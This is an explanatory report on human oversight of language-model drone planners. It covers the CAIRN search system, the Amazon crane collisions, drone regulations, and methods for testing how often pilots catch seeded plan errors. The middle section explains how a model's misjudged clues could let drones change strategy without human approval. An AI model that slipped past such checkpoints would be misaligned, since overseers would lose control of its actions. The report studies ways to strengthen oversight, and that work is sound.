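When several people supervise a flight together, they also have to share what they know. Twenty-two crews, each with a navigator and a photographer, flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a pilot they believed to be an AI. An experimenter played the pilot from a script and made planned mistakes, such as leaving a target before the photographer had taken the picture. A crew member then had to notice the mistake and direct the pilot back.

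The best crews volunteered information about 2.0 times a minute during these failures, compared with 1.2 when nothing was wrong. In the weakest crews, the rate rose from 0.9 to 1.5. But the crews were ranked partly by how many failures they overcame, and they overcame failures by supplying information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that talking more would make a weak crew perform better. It does give a reason to tell NeLV's safety pilot the purpose of the flight before take-off if someone else typed the request.

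### A language model that decides when to ask

The NASA assistant raised every problem because its designers had scripted it to. A language model that supervises a real search has to work out for itself when a person should decide. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, describe such a system, called CAIRN, for finding missing people. Suppose several drones are looking for a girl with a red hat:

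1. A drone's camera software detects an object, and a vision-language model describes it as a red hat floating in a lake.
2. A language model rates the hat as highly relevant, because it matches the girl's description.
3. The model works out what the clue implies and proposes a "waterways search", with the shore first and the lake second.
4. Three LLM advisers, for safety, ethics and regulation, list their concerns, such as a flight through prohibited airspace.
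5. The model lists the decisions that need a person, such as approval for that flight. If it lists none, the software skips the human step.
6. The software updates its estimate of which strategy is best and assigns the drones.

The estimates also help determine whether the drones need permission. Each strategy has a probability of being the best one. When a clue supports a strategy, the software multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ, where γ reflects the clue's relevance and the system's confidence in it. The software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

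In an example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, searching the region around the girl's last known position has a probability of 65%, and searching the waterways has 12%. A clue with the highest ratings has γ = 0.8, which raises the waterways to 0.12 × 1.8 / 1.096, or about 20%, and lowers the region to 59%. The region search still dominates, so a person has to approve a switch to the waterways. If no strategy dominates, the drones may switch between those with similar probabilities and only notify the person. The system therefore moves from management by consent to management by exception when it is least certain which strategy is right.

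Two other safeguards limit what the drones do. A drone can investigate a clue without approval only if the likely benefit justifies the detour, as with a two-minute trip to a red object in a tree. Separate limits on altitude, range, battery reserve and permitted area apply whatever the language model recommends.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with GPT-4o, now an old model. Their scenarios drew on seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations, and each included two to five relevant and two to five irrelevant clues. In the published example, seven drones searched for a missing girl. The model classed a pair of spectacles as irrelevant and a doll as relevant, then proposed searching the lake after a drone found a hat. A person confirmed the change, and a drone found the girl on the shore.

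The researchers report seeing the behaviour they expected but give no error rates. They placed the relevant clues along routes the missing person might plausibly have taken, so the clues may have been more helpful than those in a real search. The simulation also left out take-off and collision avoidance. The simulation shows that the steps work together, but not how often the model asks when it should.

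### When the model doesn't ask

One way CAIRN can fail to involve a person is if the model dismisses a relevant clue, which leaves nothing to approve. Cleland-Huang and colleagues show how unreliable this judgement can be, using the example of a blue bicycle found during a search for a cyclist on a red one. In response to the same question, the model once called the blue bicycle relevant and once ruled it out.

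The model may also recognise the clue but leave the list of human decisions empty. The rule about switching strategies should prevent this, but it applies during the same LLM step that writes the list. The published description doesn't make clear whether ordinary software also enforces the rule. Software should enforce it, because comparing two probabilities doesn't require a language model.

The three advisers refer a plan to a person when they can't agree. If all three overlook a temporary airspace closure, they agree and don't refer the plan. Drawing on different standards should make this less likely, but advisers built on the same model may still miss the same things.

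The model's errors can also affect whether the drones need approval. If the model wrongly gives three clues in a row the highest ratings for the waterways, and nobody rejects them, the waterways' probability rises from 12% to 44%, ahead of the region's 41%. The drones can then move to the waterways without approval, because they are switching to the leading strategy.

The hard limits would still keep each drone inside the permitted area and protect its battery reserve, but they wouldn't stop all seven drones from searching the wrong valley, which might be the worst outcome for the missing girl. The remaining safeguard is the operator, who can read the model's reasons at any time. This safeguard is weak, given that eight of the ten NASA pilots missed the battery fault when no alert pointed it out.

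CAIRN's checks are also too slow for immediate hazards. Each LLM stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so five in a row take two and a half to nearly four minutes. That delay can be acceptable when deciding where to search next, but avoiding an obstacle needs a simple program on the aircraft.

### Two Amazon drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The collisions show how a sound plan can go out of date and what human monitors can still do, although nothing in the investigation's account indicates that a language model planned the flights. The times below come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, and from its entry for the second aircraft (NTSB Reports, 2025).

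| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone begins its departure |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet (46 m) west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet (49 m) east of the crane |

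The planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197.3 feet. If the software's data had included the crane, a check with any sensible margin would have rejected the route. But the last scan of the area came before workers raised the crane, and the next was due around midday, so a person who reviewed the first flight at 09:45 would have seen a clear path.

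The ground crew may have had an earlier chance. The crane was on site at 06:58, though not yet raised. A crew that checks for equipment that could become an obstruction, as well as for existing obstructions, might have noted the crane and asked the site when the boom would go up.

The first drone's monitors had little time to intervene. Its data stopped 99 seconds into the flight, 55 seconds after it turned east towards the crane. On a map without the crane, the flight would have looked normal. A live camera view might have shown the crane's boom, but the investigators' account doesn't cover what the monitors could see.

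The second collision was much easier to prevent. The first drone's data stopped 7 minutes and 22 seconds before the second drone departed. A rule that blocks launches on a route after an aircraft disappears there, until a person has found out why, would have kept the second drone on the ground even if nobody knew about the crane. The factual reports don't explain why the second drone departed or give a probable cause for either collision.

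Amazon's review found no problem with the drones or their technology, according to CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. The company added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. More frequent scans would help but still leave gaps. With five hours between scans, a crane raised at a random time would go unseen for two and a half hours on average. Sensors on the aircraft or direct reports from building sites could shorten that time.

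### What the rules required in early December 2026

None of the main US and EU rules for civilian drones specifically requires a person to approve a plan made by a language model. The rules differ more on whether a person must be able to intervene.

| Rule | Does a person have to review the plan? | Must a person be able to intervene in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA Part 107 | No separate approval, but the pilot must assess the conditions before flight | Yes |
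| FAA Part 108 (proposed) | Not settled until the final rule | A flight coordinator would oversee the flight and intervene if necessary |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | No separate approval, but the pilot must check the conditions before flight | Yes in the open category, not always in the specific category |
| EASA's AI guidance | No general duty | No general duty, and the expected human authority depends on the system |

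Part 107 covers most small commercial drones in the US. It generally requires the aircraft to stay within the pilot's sight and makes the remote pilot responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*. Section 107.49 requires the pilot to assess the weather, airspace and ground hazards before the flight, and section 107.19 requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. An LLM-assisted planner that locks the pilot out after take-off would therefore be a problem even if its plan had no errors.

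In August 2025 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published its Part 108 proposal for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the final version was still under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had held it since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The proposal was not yet binding, and its wording could still change.

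Under the proposal, flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary, and they wouldn't need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's reasoning that the role of the pilot "has and will continue to decrease". DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected that coordinators could send only high-level commands and couldn't control the aircraft directly. For example, a coordinator might be able to press "hold" or "return" but not steer around an obstacle. The designer would have to make those few commands safe at every point of the route.

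Amazon's Arizona flights operated under Part 135, which governs air carriers, with an FAA exemption, and came under neither rule. A builder therefore has to check the conditions of its particular approval as well as the general rules.

EU Regulation 2019/947 sorts most drone flights into categories by risk. In the open category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, the pilot must be able to maintain control except when the link to the drone fails. The specific category covers riskier flights and can include autonomous operations, which the regulation defines as operations where the remote pilot can't intervene. For these operations, the drone's operator must assign the pilot's duties in some other way. Whether a pilot needs an override in the specific category depends on the authorisation and its risk assessment.

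The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning also offers non-binding guidance on AI in aviation. It distinguishes systems that assist a person from those that share decisions with one, and it ties the expected human oversight to the system's authority. For NeLV's parser, this would mean that a person makes the decisions with the software's help. A model that changes a search strategy during flight and only notifies the operator would need a stronger case, including evidence that the operator could understand the change and reverse it in time.

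## Testing whether the checkpoints catch errors

As of early December 2026, no known published trial had measured how many errors pilots catch in drone flight plans written by a language model. *UAV-SwarmAgent* only proposes a user study of error detection. Builders who want a catch rate therefore have to run their own test.

Some developers treat approval as a guarantee against errors. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, the operator can see a summary, the model's reasoning and the code before giving final approval. The paper describes this as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". Running the approved code unchanged prevents new errors after approval, but an error already in the code gets through unless the operator notices it.

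The nearest evidence from 2026 comes from a laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used logs to trace who introduced, noticed and fixed each error when a person worked with a team of AI agents. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that the paper calls "cogs". These aren't catch rates, because another agent may have found an error before the person could, and the logs can't include errors that nobody noticed. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

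### How to run the test

The following procedure would give a builder a catch rate and a false rejection rate for each checkpoint.

1. Define the errors. The tester lists the kinds of error the checkpoint should stop and the latest moment at which a catch still counts. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also advises specifying what information the reviewers will have.

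2. Prepare sound plans. Two experts check each one separately, and the tester leaves out any plan they disagree about, since nobody could score a pilot's decision on it.

3. Copy each plan and seed one error in the copy. The tester then runs the later stages on the faulty version. If the text plan has the wrong radius but the map still shows the right one, the pilot can spot a mismatch that a real error wouldn't produce.

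4. Mix the plans. Each pilot sees only one version of a mission, either sound or faulty, in random order. Because other pilots see the other version, a difficult mission doesn't distort the comparison.

5. Use qualified pilots under normal workload, with the usual number of aircraft, radio calls and deadlines. The tester tells them that some plans may be faulty, but not how many.

6. Record whether the pilot noticed the fault, explained it correctly and corrected it, and how long each step took.

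7. Keep the seeded plans away from real aircraft, either by testing in a simulator or by blocking the upload.

The errors should cover every stage, as in these examples.

| Stage | Seeded error | The pilot catches it by |
|---|---|---|
| Text plan | The search radius is 5 km, but the mission brief gives 3 | Correcting the radius |
| Route | One accepted stop is missing | Restoring the stop or rejecting the route |
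| Path | A leg enters controlled airspace without clearance | Moving the leg or obtaining clearance |
| Trajectory | An altitude above ground becomes an altitude above sea level | Correcting the reference or rejecting the file |
| Flight | The battery drains faster than planned | Bringing the aircraft down safely while it has enough charge |

The tester can also put the fault in the request itself. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* includes a test prompt for a flight to a point 50 kilometres away at a height of 20 metres, farther than most small multirotors can fly. If the planner accepts this request, the pilot has an error to catch even though the planner interpreted the request correctly.

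With separate records of whether pilots noticed a fault and whether they corrected it, the builder can tell what to repair. Suppose pilots let 12 faulty plans through. If they never noticed the fault in ten of them, the display needs improvement. If they noticed all 12 faults but made the wrong correction in ten, the editing controls or the explanation of the fault are a more likely cause.

### Sixty faulty plans in a thousand

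Suppose pilots review 1,000 plans, of which 60 are faulty. They reject 80% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Sound plans | 94 | 846 | 940 |
| Total | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

The checkpoint lowers the share of faulty plans from 6% before review to 1.4% of those that go ahead. But about two thirds of the rejected plans are sound, because sound plans far outnumber faulty ones. Pilots who see this every day may well become slower to object.

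Signal detection theory separates two things: how well people can tell faulty plans from sound ones, and how readily they reject a plan. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint signal, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that each plan gives the pilot some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty plans look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. The pilot rejects any plan that looks worse than some threshold. The distance between the averages of the two groups is the sensitivity, d′:

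d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 80% and 10%, this gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. The response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

In the example, c is about 0.22. A positive value means that the pilot leans towards accepting plans.

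If the sensitivity stays at 2.12 and only the threshold moves, the same 1,000 plans produce very different results.

| Pilot's threshold | Sound plans rejected | Faulty plans rejected | Faulty plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to reject | 188 (20%) | 54 (90%) | 6 |
| As in the example | 94 (10%) | 48 (80%) | 12 |
| Slow to reject | 19 (2%) | 32 (53%) | 28 |

Pilots who are told to be more careful may therefore catch 90% of faulty plans instead of 80% without judging plans any better, but they would also reject 94 more sound plans. A better display could instead raise their sensitivity. At a d′ of 3, pilots who still reject 10% of sound plans would catch about 57 of the 60 faulty ones.

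The tester should report each kind of error separately, because a single value of d′ can hide a complete failure on one kind. For example, the 48 catches could all be fuel and airspace errors, and the 12 misses could all be priorities that the parser dropped. The 80% average would then combine a catch rate of 100% for the first group with 0% for the second.

### Why two checks don't simply multiply

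Suppose software misses 10% of faulty plans and a pilot misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 10% × 20%, or 2%, of faulty plans get past both checks. Out of 60 faulty plans, that would be about one.

But the software and the pilot may rely on the same outdated map, in which case both will miss a crane that isn't on it. In the worst case, the pilot misses every faulty plan that the software misses, so 10% get through, or six of the 60. The pilot then adds no protection, despite catching 80% of faulty plans when tested alone. If the map causes half of the software's misses, at least 5% of faulty plans get through, two and a half times the estimate that assumes independent errors.

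The share of faulty plans that get past both checks is the software's miss rate multiplied by the pilot's miss rate *on the plans that the software missed*. The second rate is hard to guess because these plans may be harder to check than average, and a pilot who sees that the software has passed a plan may check it less carefully.

A tester needs to check the same set of plans in three ways: with software alone, with pilots who don't see the software's results, and with pilots who do. In the third, pilots should see exactly what they would see in service. Pilots shouldn't review the same mission twice, because they might remember the fault.

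*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* illustrates this comparison with an imaginary organisation that detects 91.1% of errors with its automated checker and 50% without it, with false alarms at 5% in both cases. In the paper's model, evidence is measured by the square of sensitivity, which is about 9.0 with the checker and 2.7 without it, so the checker supplies about 70% of the evidence. If the organisation tested only with the checker running, it would see the 91% detection rate and might not realise how much that rate would fall if the checker failed.

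Software can also draw the pilot's attention to the wrong place. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched for an object among 48 in a room, sometimes with a cue in a head-mounted display. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. The most effective type of cue was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. So if a validator highlights suspicious legs on the map, a test should include plans in which it highlights a harmless leg while the fault is elsewhere.

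False rejections also accumulate. If the software rejects 5% of sound plans and the pilot independently rejects 10%, together they reject 14.5%. A third check might catch a few more errors, but the builder also has to count the sound plans it rejects.

### What thirty trials can show

If pilots catch all 30 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval after n trials without a miss is

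1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. Thirty trials give 9.5%, and 300 give 1.0%. A single miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

Testers often want a separate result for each kind of error, which makes the problem worse. Thirty trials divided among six kinds of error give only five trials per kind. Even if pilots catch all five errors of one kind, their true miss rate for that kind could be as high as 45%. A small test therefore can't show that a checkpoint is good, though it can expose a bad one, since three misses in five would be alarming.

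These limits assume independent trials, but reviews by the same pilot aren't independent. Suppose ten pilots each review 30 faulty plans, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between pilots. Under the usual correction for clustered data, the 300 reviews provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Having more pilots review fewer plans each would provide more information from the same number of reviews.

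For example, 40 pilots could each review 50 plans, five of them faulty. At two minutes per plan, each pilot would work for 100 minutes. The test would produce 200 decisions on faulty plans and 1,800 on sound ones. If the pilots caught 80% of the faulty plans, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points after the same correction.

Comparing two displays requires more data. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. Suppose a new display raises the catch rate from 50% to 69% while false rejections stay at 5%. This large practical improvement raises d′ by only 0.5. With 100 cases of each type per display, the difference would not be statistically significant about 70% of the time.

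### When faults become rare

A tester gets the most information per hour by making half the plans faulty. But pilots may catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare.

In one experiment on supervisory control, people often failed to catch the automation's errors. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors: it missed one target and reported another that wasn't there. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. The miss is more like a validator overlooking a fault, because nothing on the screen prompts the person to look. Because every participant saw the same two errors, the experiment doesn't show how much better people would have done if errors had been more frequent.

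*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the advice was wrong. In each of 120 missions, 193 novices chose between two uninhabited vehicles, with advice that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Among people given the more detailed explanations, those with the less reliable advice rejected 76% of the wrong plans, while those with the more reliable advice rejected 65%. Reliability made no significant difference with the simpler explanations, or across both kinds of explanation combined (p = 0.11), so this is only modest evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

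In an earlier experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand, so the better detection doesn't mean that unreliable automation is helpful.

The strongest evidence on rare faults comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter, a weapon in a bag or a tumour. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared targets that appeared in about half of the trials with rarer ones, which mostly appeared in 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change significantly. In some studies, the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and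 40%.

The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. Its size is less certain because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Pilots seldom get such clear feedback, so some laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for drone planning. But a safe landing after a missed fault can make the plan seem sound. Reviewing a route also differs from searching a picture, because a dropped priority isn't visible on the map.

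A better planner makes flying safer overall, even if pilots become less alert. Suppose the planner in the worked example improves until only six plans in 1,000 are faulty. If pilots also move to the slow-to-reject threshold and catch 53%, about three faulty plans get through, compared with 12 before. Even if pilots caught nothing, only six would get through. However, a safety case would no longer hold if it multiplied the new fault rate by the old 20% miss rate to get about one missed fault per 1,000 plans.

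False rejections help explain why pilots might become less willing to reject plans. If they kept rejecting 10% of sound plans, they would stop 99 sound flights to catch about five faulty ones, which few organisations would tolerate for long. As planners improve, raising pilots' sensitivity therefore matters more than urging them to reject more plans.

A builder can run a short session with many seeded errors to test which kinds pilots can recognise, and a longer one, with errors about as rare as in service, to test whether pilots still look for them. If errors are too rare for the longer session to be practical, the builder should treat the catch rate from the short one as optimistic.

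### Seeding errors in daily work

Airports already plant faults during normal work. Their Threat Image Projection systems add a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and notify screeners immediately when they find it. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard have to take extra training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two letters that were each present in 10% of displays. They found 75.6% of the real targets when extra ones were planted and 68.0% when none were. Another experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from feedback.

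When all the planted targets were of one letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. If a drone company seeds only airspace violations, its pilots may similarly get better at finding those without noticing more dropped priorities. The students also saw about one planted target for every three to five ordinary displays. At one seeded plan for every five real ones, a company that flies 1,000 missions would have to ask its pilots to review 200 extra plans.

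Daily seeding may also make pilots more alert, in which case the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. The software should reveal each seeded error as soon as the pilot has decided, and it must block the faulty file whatever the decision.

### What ordinary logs can and can't show

In the worked example, pilots who rejected 142 plans at random would have the same approval rate (85.8%) and the same number of overrides, but would catch only eight or nine of the 60 faulty plans.

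A complete lack of overrides is more revealing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing its work. It takes many plans to show this. If 6% of plans contain a fault, ten in a row will contain none 54% of the time, and 50 in a row about 5% of the time.

Satisfaction can even rise when pilots miss errors. In the experiment with two failures in 40 minutes, trust increased among the people who missed the failures and decreased among those who noticed them. A survey of pilots after a month of undetected errors could therefore show growing confidence in the planner.

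Useful logs record enough to reconstruct each decision:

- the exact version of the plan, and the data and warnings on the screen;
- which items the pilot opened, and how long the review took compared with the time available;
- the decision, the reason for it and every edit;
- any fault that came to light later, with who or what found it first.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a record of the reviewer's own judgement, made before the machine's recommendation appears. If pilots mark a rough direction first, the log can show how often they disagreed with the planner and how often they deferred to it. Han and colleagues also call for tamper-resistant logs, which matter when a company uses them to defend an approval after an accident.

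Even good logs overstate the catch rate, because they contain all the faults that pilots caught but only some of those they missed. Suppose pilots catch 48 of 60 faulty plans and accept the other 12, four of which later cause visible trouble. The log then contains 48 catches and four misses, which gives a catch rate of 92% when the true rate is 80%.

Independent experts could recheck a random sample of accepted plans to look for the other eight. But only 1.4% of accepted plans are faulty, so a sample of 100 would contain no faulty plans about a quarter of the time. Rechecking works better when the experts focus on missions where a missed error would do the most harm and use newer maps and weather records than the pilot had. Any fault they find can then become a seeded error in the next test.
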